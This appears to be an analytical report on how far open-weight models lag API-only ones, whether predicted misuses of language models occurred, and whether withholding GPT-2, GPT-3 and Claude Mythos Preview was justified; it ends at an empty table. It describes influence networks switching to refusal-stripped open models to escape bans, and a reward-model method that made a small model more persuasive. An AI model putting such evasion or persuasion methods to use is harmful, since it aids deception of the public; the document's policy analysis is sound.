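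By 2026 parameter count had become a less reliable guide to how much computation a model needs. Google's Gemma 4 family, released that April, includes a version with 25.2 billion parameters that uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the parameters are divided into many groups and the model selects a few groups for each token. The model runs at a speed closer to that of a 4-billion-parameter model, and at 4 bits per parameter its file takes up 14.6 gigabytes, so it fits on a laptop with enough memory. Google also offers a 12-billion-parameter version, at 7.2 gigabytes, and a smaller one called E4B, at 4.6 gigabytes.

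The 25-billion-parameter version needs as much memory as a medium-sized model but little more computing per token than Phi-3-mini, so whether it counts as small depends on which of the two matters. It may also store more factual knowledge than its computing per token suggests, since Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total number of parameters predicts its factual knowledge better than the number it uses per token.

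A similar Alibaba model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, suggests that the lag for models of this size was still under a year in early 2026. It is the hosted version of a model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. In February 2026 it scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier, in April 2025. Qwen's margin of error runs from 141 to 151, so the two may be equally capable. The hosted version might perform differently from the downloadable weights.

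### The shorter lag of large open models

The best open models of any size are closer to the best API-only models than small open models are, but hardly anyone can run them at home. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had lagged by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

To get the four-month figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method counts near-ties in the open model's favor. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and companies don't always release their best models. The lag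 also varies by task. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each major open model with the first publicly available API-only model to reach the same score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, then counts the days between the two releases.

| Open model | Lag when its weights came out |
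|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag grows after a release until a better open model appears. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best open model from an American company, was 177 days behind. Across releases, the lag has not narrowed steadily since 2024.

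A model that is only a few months behind on an index may still not be useful to people. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only about four months behind by Raschka's count. They think the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

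These models are far too large for a personal computer. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up nearly 600 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Someone would need at least 19 RTX 5090 cards just to hold it.

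## Whether the harms feared in 2019 and 2020 followed

By late 2024 anyone could download a small model that roughly matched GPT-3.5 on many tests. OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 could be used for misleading news, impersonation, fake or abusive posts, spam and phishing. When it launched the GPT-3 API, it added radicalisation and astroturfing. In November 2019 OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it thought misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

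Three kinds of evidence can help show whether the feared harms followed. Experiments measure how generated text affects people who have agreed to read it. Investigations of real campaigns show what somebody did with a model, but rarely what effect it had. Measurements of prevalence, such as the share of phishing emails that machines write, would show how common misuse is, but they are the hardest to make accurately.

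### GPT-3 against real propaganda

For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They started with six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. They had GPT-3 write three new versions of each article, giving it a sentence or two with the main claim and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style.

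Each participant rated the claims of articles on four topics without reading anything about them. They then read an article on each of the other two topics, either real propaganda or text written by GPT-3, and rated its claims.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Any of GPT-3's 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
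| GPT-3's articles, written from a better-worded prompt | 46.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| The most persuasive GPT-3 article on each topic, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

With no human editing, GPT-3's articles had about 83% of the effect of the real ones. A few minutes of work by a fluent English speaker closed most of the remaining gap. The last row overstates GPT-3's effect, because the researchers picked the most persuasive articles using the same survey answers that measured their effect, so some of them probably scored well by chance. A propagandist would have to guess in advance which article would work best.

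The real propaganda was also fairly easy to match, since only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy. The researchers gave people an article to read and asked their opinions immediately afterward, whereas a real propagandist first has to get people to read it. Goldstein warned, in an interview with the journalist Micah Hanks, against assuming that a campaign is effective because it uses AI.

The experiment did not include a small model, but at least one of those that match GPT-3 on standard tests could probably write a convincing 200-word article.

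### A small model tuned to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 language models, including the small Llama 3.1 8B, could change people's minds on political issues. Most of the 76,977 British adults recruited talked to one of the models about one of 707 issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

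Llama 3.1 8B, tuned only for ordinary conversation, moved opinions by about 6 points. The researchers added a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect to about 9 points, at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved without a reward model.

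This is a large gain for such a simple method. Among models the researchers tuned in the same way, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.8 points. GPT-4o probably took about 50 times as much compute to train as Llama 3.1 8B, and at that rate the extra compute would add about 3 points. Choosing among a dozen replies therefore made up for roughly the whole difference.

However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had tuned through OpenAI's API. Someone with only open models might be able to build an equally good one, but the researchers didn't test this. That person would also need tens of thousands of conversations, with a measure of how much each one changed the participant's opinion. A simpler method, training Llama to imitate the most persuasive conversations, didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

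Small models know fewer facts than large ones, but this may not make them much less persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. An automated fact-checker rated roughly 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's claims inaccurate, about the same share as for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5. Telling a larger Llama model to make up information led it to make more false claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive.

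A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. But Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they doubt whether people would hold long political discussions with an AI in their own time, which seriously limits how far the 9-point effect applies outside a survey.

### Misleading news

The clearest evidence from a real campaign concerns DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other sites almost word for word. On 20 September it began publishing rewritten versions, one of which included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines the 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023.

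After it began using GPT-3, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. It also covered more topics. It had relied on a few highly partisan sites, but now it could take neutral reports from mainstream outlets and use the model to add the slant. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine from before and after the change, and found no significant difference in how persuasive the articles were or how credible the site seemed. GPT-3 apparently let the operators publish more without a loss of quality, though something else at the site may have changed at the same time.

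DC Weekly averaged 94 articles a day over the whole period. If each article were 800 tokens long, Phi-3-mini could write that many on one phone in under two hours, not counting the time needed to process the source articles.

But DC Weekly's success did not come from its generated articles. Its best-known story falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe the site's fictional stories as carefully crafted and think the generated articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper.

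The security company Recorded Future tracks the wider network as CopyCop. Recorded Future (2024) described how CopyCop used generative AI to plagiarise mainstream media. The network had set up more than 300 websites in 2025 by September, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). It had probably also stopped relying on Western AI services and was running a modified Llama 3 8B on its own servers. The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury have reported that Russian military intelligence paid for these servers.

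The evidence that CopyCop runs its own Llama model is fairly strong. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely operates the sites, has publicly mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. He has also shown a television crew a program that uses software for running models locally. The evidence that the model has 8 billion parameters is weaker. One CopyCop article included generated text that gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. Recorded Future chose the closest match among Meta's models, listed with a cutoff of March 2023, and named its two most popular modified versions as candidates. Recorded Future also calls the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others.

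Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals makes it worse at following instructions. Some CopyCop articles contain stray model output about unclear source text or a need for more context. But DC Weekly published similar output when it used OpenAI's model, so removing refusals can't be the only cause.

Recorded Future considers CopyCop's impact significant compared with other Russian networks, and a 2026 study listed by Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub covers its activity around that year's election in Hungary. But the language model again seems to have mostly produced filler. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only rewritten news and none of the network's own fabricated stories. Those stories typically relied on deepfakes, forged documents and interviews with fake whistleblowers, and friendly influencers spread them. The model was probably more useful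 for reaching new audiences, since the network began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

Misleading news did increase in at least one well-documented campaign, and a small open model probably wrote some of it. The model's contribution was modest, since the network had managed well enough with an API-only model. Open weights mainly gave the network a supply of text that no company could cut off.

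### Fake posts on social media

GPT-3 could already write convincing posts. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people could not distinguish GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were also slightly worse at recognising false tweets as false when GPT-3 had written them, scoring 0.89 compared with 0.92 for false tweets written by people.

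*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 X accounts that used language models to reply to other people's posts. The accounts posed as conservative Americans and posted more than 130,000 replies in 2024. They mostly gave opinions in support of Republican candidates and seldom made outright false claims. Many replies were about sport, probably as camouflage. This is astroturfing, one of the uses OpenAI had said it would cut off.

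Like the Russian network, this one started with an OpenAI model. In June 2024 it switched to Dolphin, an open model tuned to refuse fewer requests, whose name appeared in some of the posts. The network began posting much more at about the same time, though the first presidential debate was also approaching. Dolphin came in several sizes, including versions based on Mistral 7B and on the much larger Mixtral 8x7B, so it is unclear whether the network used a small model.

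By mid-September the posts had received 5,584 likes and reposts, about one for every 23 posts. A typical post got several dozen views, so the network may have reached a fair number of people who scrolled past. The network backed the losing candidate in both Republican primaries it targeted. Linvill told Axios that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters in 2024 (*AI is already making it easier to spread election lies*, 2024).

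Other operators have kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI thought likely came from China. They wrote as fictitious Americans and Chinese immigrants and used ChatGPT to help automate their posting. Two months later, OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that had been promoting a self-described "expert community", according to its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

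Campaigns that use machine-written posts are now discovered regularly, and open models have generated some of the text. But there is no good evidence that these posts have changed many opinions.

### Impersonation, spam and phishing

Pages that impersonate an organisation or a journalist are believable mostly because of the logo, the web address and the stolen name, which don't require a language model. CopyCop built a site that copied the French public broadcaster France Télévisions, and another of its sites published an article under the name of a real Romanian journalist.

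A model helps an impersonator more when the impersonator has to hold a conversation. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reports that people used ChatGPT for romance scams and fake legal services. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines, a scam that probably came from Cambodia, and deceptive employment schemes. According to VICE's *AI-Generated Propaganda Is Just as Persuasive as the Real Thing*, OpenAI and Microsoft announced in February 2024 that several governments had used the companies' AI tools for purposes that included writing text for phishing attacks.

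All of these people used API-only models or ChatGPT, so the cases don't show that open weights contributed. The evidence on open models is more general. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that criminals increasingly build malicious services on open models with their refusals removed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which draws on 8,608 online collections of modified models, finds that modified models comply with unsafe requests much more often than the unmodified versions, which complied 19.2% of the time. But people also modify models for fiction, research and other reasons, so the number of modified models doesn't show how many are used by criminals.

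It is much harder to establish whether spam and phishing have increased as a result. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks misusing its services in under two years. That figure covers only what one company detected on its own services and reported. It also includes influence operations and hacking, and it can't be converted into a share of all phishing.

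In principle, a researcher could estimate the share of machine-written messages by running a detector on a large sample. Suppose the detector flags a share *f* of the messages, recognises a share *d* of machine-written ones, and wrongly flags a share *a* of those that people wrote. The true share of machine-written messages is then

$$p = \frac{f - a}{d - a}$$

If a detector catches 95% of machine-written messages, wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, and flags 5.9% of a sample, then machines wrote 1% of the sample. If it wrongly flags only 4% of human-written messages, machines wrote about 2%, so a difference of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate doubles the estimate. Phishing messages are also often short, which makes detection less reliable, and honest people use language models to translate or correct their emails. Even a perfect estimate would not show which model wrote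 the messages.

People now use language models for spam and scams. The case reports give no reliable measure of whether spam and scams have increased overall, and they don't show how much of any increase small open models caused.

### Radicalisation

The evidence on radicalisation is the thinnest of all. In 2019 the Middlebury researchers showed that a tuned GPT-2 could imitate extremist writing, but they didn't test its effect on readers. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism has since graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 leading models, using a list of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism. Its account of this work, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, defines uplift as what the model provides beyond what a person could find in ordinary public sources.

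By this standard, a model that writes more propaganda may add little, because extremist manifestos and speeches are already online. A chatbot that argues with one person at a time could add more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and they warn that people with little computing power could use tuned open models to promote radical ideologies. But their participants discussed ordinary political issues, such as housing and taxation, and shifting someone's opinion a few points on one of these is very different from drawing them into an extremist movement.

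Neither the benchmark nor the persuasion experiment measures whether more people have become radicalised since 2019. The concern is still plausible, but there is no demonstrated effect to attribute to small open models.

### Why it is hard to tell which model wrote a text

A company that offers a model only through an API can use its records to connect a text to the account that requested it. Help Net Security reported one case in which OpenAI matched posts from six accounts on X to a batch of comments generated with a single ChatGPT account. When people download a model and run it themselves, its developer has no such records.

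The public record contains dozens of cases involving ChatGPT and only a few involving open models, but this doesn't mean that people misuse ChatGPT more. OpenAI can search its own logs, whereas investigators usually learn about an open model only because its operators make mistakes. DC Weekly and the network on X both published text in which the model commented on its instructions. More careful operators could well be running an unknown number of similar campaigns undetected.

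Even a leaked comment is weak evidence of which model was used. A small open model trained on ChatGPT's replies may have learned to call itself a product of OpenAI. DC Weekly's note mentioned GPT-3, but OpenAI was offering both GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in September 2023, and the site's operators could have been using either.

A single campaign can also involve several models. In the cases Axios covered in *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), operators typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out their plans with other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages.

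One OpenAI case shows that a provider may see only a small part of an operation. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a much larger set of covert operations, so OpenAI learned of work that was happening elsewhere. If the user had written those reports with a downloaded model, OpenAI would probably have known only about the refused request.

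Identifying the model does not show who was using it. A researcher quoted in DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) said that another network of automated accounts could be the work of a group or one person. Linvill and Warren thought a lone enthusiast was unlikely to be behind the network they studied, given the number of accounts and the skill involved. They suspected a domestic political campaign but could not name one.

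Developers of open models can do little about abuse once people have downloaded the models. Meta declined to say who is responsible for such abuse or how people might report it, and pointed instead to its safety tools and its guide to responsible use, according to Carrier Management (2026). Microsoft said that before it releases its models, it assesses the risks of people running them on their own servers.

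## Whether withholding models was justified, then and in 2026

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do little about misuse, so the most important decision is whether to publish the weights. OpenAI delayed publishing GPT-2's weights for nine months and has never published those of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Critics have called the GPT-2 delay pointless and said that OpenAI offered access through an API for business reasons. Defenders have answered that OpenAI could not know how people would use the models, or that the delay gave everyone time to prepare.

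### What withholding cost researchers

One argument that the delay was needless is that others could rebuild GPT-2 cheaply. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, estimated the price the day after OpenAI's announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He thought ten rented servers with eight graphics chips each could train GPT-2 in a month for about $50,000, or twice that with trial and error. A group willing to take ten months could instead buy eight chips and a machine to hold them for about $20,000.

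Howard expected the most serious misuse to come from a foreign government, which could easily afford to reproduce GPT-2. Small organisations could not afford to, even though some might have built defences or wanted to learn what the model could do. Withholding GPT-2 may therefore have kept it mainly from people who posed no threat.

Grover's developers argued that publishing large models that can generate fake news would help defenders. Their largest version recognised text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on text from a smaller GPT-2 did worse on text from a larger one, so researchers who had only the small version were at a disadvantage in building a detector for the full model.

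The delay may even have encouraged people to copy GPT-2. Jack Clark (2024), who helped make and explain the decision as OpenAI's policy director, suspects in *Import AI 375* that fewer groups would have replicated the model if OpenAI had released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. OpenGPT-2's developers published their replication partly for that reason. But fewer replications wouldn't have made the model any less available, because anyone could have used OpenAI's published weights.

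Most defensive research could proceed without GPT-2's weights. In May 2019 OpenAI published sample texts from all four versions, which is what someone needs to train a detector. Its most accurate detector was built on RoBERTa, a model that doesn't generate text, and worked better than one built on a GPT-2 of the same size. Two of its partners, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied the model's biases and how easily software could detect its text after further training. The loss to other researchers was real but modest, mainly a nine-month wait to examine the inside of the largest version while the smaller ones gradually became available.

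Withholding GPT-3 was much worse for researchers. OpenAI offered academics access to the API, but it started with very few of them and had tens of thousands of applicants. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* describes two further problems with API-only models. Safety filters can make some research impossible, such as simulating online behavior that includes abusive posts. Developers also retire old models, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and then nobody can repeat experiments that used them.

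### A decision made under uncertainty

OpenAI could publish GPT-2 later, but it could never take it back. Waiting can be sensible in such a situation even if serious harm is unlikely. Let *p* be the chance that immediate release would do serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, *r* the share of it that a delay would prevent, and *D* the cost of the delay to research and other legitimate uses. The delay is worthwhile if

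$$p \, r \, H > D$$

Suppose the chance of serious harm is 5% and a delay would prevent a tenth of it (*r* = 0.1). Delay is then justified only if the harm would be more than 200 times as large as the loss from waiting. A disrupted election could conceivably be that much worse than nine months of inconvenience for researchers. But if someone else is about to publish an equally good model, *r* is close to zero and waiting achieves almost nothing, however large the possible harm.

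Solaiman and colleagues wrote that before OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it was unsure whether other laboratories would publish similar systems, or how soon. By the end of August it knew of several replications, and one group had published its copy. Withholding the model was therefore reasonable in February but hard to defend on safety grounds by September.

Howard defended a short delay by comparing it with computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally helps others prepare before publishing the details. Publishing without warning creates a "zero-day" threat, one that defenders have had no days to prepare for, and Howard did not want this to become normal in AI. He expected a replication to take at least a couple of months. But he also worried that withholding the model would leave people with fewer defences, and he ended unsure whether OpenAI should release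 it.

The comparison is imperfect because a software company can use those months to fix the flaw, whereas nobody could fix the public's tendency to believe a plausible article. The nearest equivalent to a fix was a detector, which missed some machine-written text and wrongly flagged some human-written text.

Clark's criticism of the 2019 decision is more damaging because he accepts that OpenAI predicted the right kinds of misuse. Those misuses did happen, but mostly years later and with much better models, and Clark thinks they have mattered less than OpenAI expected. He considers the most disruptive use so far to be low-grade content made to earn money online, which wasn't on OpenAI's list of misuses.

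Clark thinks OpenAI made this mistake because it had imagined an "evil OpenAI", an attacker with OpenAI's skills and resources. Few such attackers existed. Most misuse of language models began only when services such as ChatGPT made them easy to use. OpenAI had also tested only some of its fears. It ran a study of generated news, but no experiment supported its warning about impersonation.

Without such evidence, the argument from uncertainty can justify withholding almost any model, since someone can always imagine a harmful use. The argument is much stronger when a developer estimates the likelihood of harm and says what would change its decision. OpenAI did neither when it withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019.

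### What people did with the nine months

Withholding a model's weights can only briefly keep others from catching up. Clark estimated that the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen from $100,000 to $500 in five years, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes so much cheaper. His figures were rough, but his conclusion holds because the cost has continued to fall.

If withholding a model can only cause a delay, it makes sense to judge it by how people used the delay. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so nine months was long enough to do something useful. OpenAI built its detector, ran the partner studies and worked with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, on norms for publishing research. Clark also testified before the US Congress that June.

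Gehrmann and colleagues built GLTR, a tool that highlights how predictable each word in a text is. Solaiman and colleagues report that GLTR raised untrained people's accuracy at recognising generated text from 54% to 72%.

The results for public awareness were less impressive. OpenAI had hoped the delay would help people become a little more skeptical of what they read, but none of the readers in the Cornell study suspected a machine author. The study gives no sign that people had adapted, though it didn't measure awareness in the general population.

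This work also probably did not require a delay after the announcement. OpenAI could have built the detector and commissioned the studies first, then announced and released the model together with them. Howard thought that showing something is possible is often the hardest step in developing a technology. If so, the announcement itself encouraged others to start work, and the time left to prepare was already running out.

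If OpenAI had prepared in secret, though, outside researchers couldn't have contributed, and fewer people would have heard the warning. OpenAI probably needed some public delay, but a few months would have been enough for most of what it did.

### OpenAI's reasons for the API, checked against small models

OpenAI gave three reasons for keeping GPT-3 behind an API: selling access would pay for its work, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and the company could respond to misuse. With small models now available, we can check how far each reason still applies.

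Phi-3-mini runs on a phone, so the cost of running a model is no longer much of a reason to keep one at GPT-3.5's level behind an API. Cost is still a reason for the largest models, which need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and for people who need more factual knowledge than a small model can hold.

OpenAI can still cut off a user, but the user can switch to an open model. The Russian CopyCop network and the network of fake American accounts on X both switched. OpenAI's control remains useful because it exposes some campaigns and some banned users may give up, but it can no longer prevent a determined person from generating ordinary propaganda or spam.

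Only the first reason, revenue, is as strong as it was in 2020, which supports the view that the API served commerce first. After OpenAI shut GPT-3 down, the model no longer brought in any money, and open models had already overtaken it. Publishing its weights would have added very little risk of misuse, but OpenAI kept them private. It may have wanted to protect its methods, avoid legal questions about the training data or save itself the trouble, so the decision doesn't settle what its motives were in 2020.

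OpenAI's next move was also somewhat at odds with its own warnings. In November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues wrote that people might build a public API for generating text at scale because GPT-2 was hard to use. They called the possibility that easy interfaces could let unskilled people misuse the technology "a substantial threat". OpenAI opened its own API seven months later.

OpenAI's early controls turned away people who wanted to pay, which suggests that it cared about more than revenue. But it had dropped the advance reviews by the time it launched ChatGPT. Most likely, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to offer an API in 2020, and increasingly favoured revenue and wider access when these conflicted with strict controls.

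Whether OpenAI was right to withhold the weights depends on how much additional harm people could have done with them, not on the company's motives. An API can be profitable and also safer than open weights.

### Why later releases don't settle the question

Models far better than GPT-2 have been freely available for years without a disaster. This does not show that OpenAI could safely have released GPT-2 in February 2019, because conditions had changed by the time the better models came out. Researchers had built detectors, many readers had heard of AI-written text, and anyone who wanted to misuse a model had plenty to choose from. Each new release therefore added less risk than an equally capable model would have added in early 2019.

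The lack of proven harm also does not show that the delay worked, because there might have been just as little harm without it. Measuring the effect would require comparing the harm after a February release with the harm after a November release, and only one of these happened.

OpenGPT-2, a full-size replication, was public for the last few months of the delay, and OpenAI's monitoring found no significant move towards misuse in that period. This suggests that publishing the full GPT-2 in August would not have led to much visible misuse by November. However, the replication had far less publicity than the original, and it came too late to show what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in the spring.

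The behaviour of real propagandists is better evidence that an early release would have done little harm. DC Weekly, the Russian site that later used GPT-3, was still copying other outlets' articles almost word for word in the summer of 2023, more than three and a half years after the full GPT-2 became available for anyone to download. The site's operators apparently didn't find it worth using, which fits Clark's point about ease of use. Unlike the argument about later models, this suggests that GPT-2 wasn't good or convenient enough to be dangerous, whether or not society had prepared.

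### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposes six steps for estimating how much risk an open model adds. The next table applies them to two of the cases already described.

| Step | Full GPT-2 in 2019 | A small open model used by CopyCop in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Someone automates misleading news | A state-backed network fills fake news sites |
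| Existing risk | People wrote such articles by hand, and smaller GPT-2s were public | The network could already use API-only models |
| Existing defences | Platforms tracked accounts and posting patterns | Platforms still did this, and AI companies banned users |
| Evidence of added risk | A small, statistically insignificant rise in credibility over the next size down | A supply of text that no company could cut off |
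| Possible new defences | A detector with about 95% accuracy on long passages | Action against the sites and accounts |
| Main uncertainty | What skilled groups did in private | How many similar networks nobody has found |

In both cases there is little evidence of added risk, which is a common problem. The paper examined seven studies of misuse and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. The studies of disinformation and spear-phishing (phishing messages written for a particular person) lacked both an account of existing defences and evidence of added risk. The paper stresses that these gaps don't make the studies' conclusions wrong. It did find a considerable added risk from open image generators, which people have used to make sexual images of others without their consent.

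Whether withholding a model is justified depends heavily on what people would use without it. A small open model adds a lot compared with writing every message by hand, but perhaps very little compared with using ChatGPT. The first comparison measures the effect of language models in general, while the second measures the effect of publishing weights. People who disagree about open models often make different comparisons.

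An experiment could measure both effects. Researchers would give three groups the same task, such as writing simulated phishing emails, and the same amount of time and money. One group would use only a search engine and a word processor, another a commercial API with its safeguards, and the third a small open model without refusals. Comparing the first two groups would show what a protected API adds, and comparing the last two would show what open weights add beyond that. Hackenburg and colleagues made a fairly similar comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, but they measured how persuasive the models were, not what someone could achieve with them despite platform defences.

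Researchers would also need to know what happens after a company bans a user. API controls prevent little if most banned users resume at the same scale within days, but if many stop or return with lower-quality material, publishing weights removes a valuable protection. The most useful evidence on the effect of release dates would be regular samples of spam and propaganda from before and after each release, checked with detectors whose error rates are known. Nobody appears to have collected such samples in 2019.

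Marginal risk also has limits as a guide to release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* points out that the framework doesn't weigh the benefits of release and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Every release also changes the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each raise the total risk by 5%, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total rises by 63%. Google used this kind of reasoning for Gemma 2 when it said that more powerful open models already existed.

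### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of crying wolf

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* called this the first such decision by a major developer since GPT-2. Anthropic feared that people would use the model to find and exploit software flaws. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the company limited access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, under its Project Glasswing programme.

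In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, saw Anthropic's warning about Mythos as a repeat of OpenAI's trick with GPT-2 in 2019, a pattern he summed up as "scare, hype, release". He pointed out that Jack Clark and Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei had all worked on the GPT-2 announcement, that Anthropic's valuation rose after the warning, and that the company put the model on sale two months later with some safeguards added. The deeplearning.ai newsletter *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also compared Anthropic's approach with OpenAI's early one, but allowed that the caution might be justified.

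The companies' financial interest is a good reason to check their warnings, but it doesn't make the warnings false. As evidence, OpenAI in 2019 mostly listed things people might do with GPT-2, while Anthropic published results of what Mythos Preview had already done, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in a test with known flaws in the Firefox browser, where the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that would let an attacker crash any machine running the system.

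Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders can check a software flaw, unlike a prediction about propaganda. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model independently. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI counted Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023.

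The Decoder also quotes maintainers of Linux and the download tool curl, who had noticed a sudden improvement in AI-generated reports of software flaws. Their comments were about AI tools in general, so they are better evidence of a general trend than of Anthropic's claims about one model. A model's success at finding flaws in tests also doesn't show how many attackers would succeed against well-defended systems. Scientific American reported that security experts took the model's abilities seriously but did not all accept the most alarming claims.

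OpenAI had to decide whether to publish GPT-2's weights, a step it could not reverse. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's weights private and decided who could use the model, so it could widen access later and narrow it again. This reduces the harm from granting too much or too little access at first.

Defenders could also make better use of the time gained by restricting access than they could in 2019. If an organisation uses Mythos Preview to find and repair a flaw, the repair remains useful after attackers get an equally good model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access alongside the eleven named partners, but those partners are mostly large companies, so Howard's old concern about shutting out small groups still applies.

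*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* concluded in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. But it assumed that growing capabilities wouldn't dramatically favour attackers and that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Project Glasswing was an attempt to preserve that better access for a little longer.

The release in June is weaker evidence of bluffing than Marcus suggests. Anthropic had already said in April that it would test new safeguards on a less risky model and then make models of Mythos's class widely available. Two months is a short time for this, and it is fair to ask whether the safeguards are good enough. But releasing a model with added protections doesn't show that it would have been safe without them. When Marcus remarks that the world had not ended by June, he repeats the mistaken inference about GPT-2,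 because most people couldn't use the model during those two months.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra more selectively. In September 2026, it announced that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. According to *Path to Astra* and related announcements, OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers and set the public version to refuse advanced cyber requests. The public could still use the model for most other purposes, but this arrangement works only while the weights stay private.

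### How long restricted access can last

Restricting the best models helps only until similar ones are available without restrictions. AISI estimated how long this took for two leading open-weight models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, by finding API-only models that performed about as well. It tested the models on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in programs, and on several "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself.

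| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|
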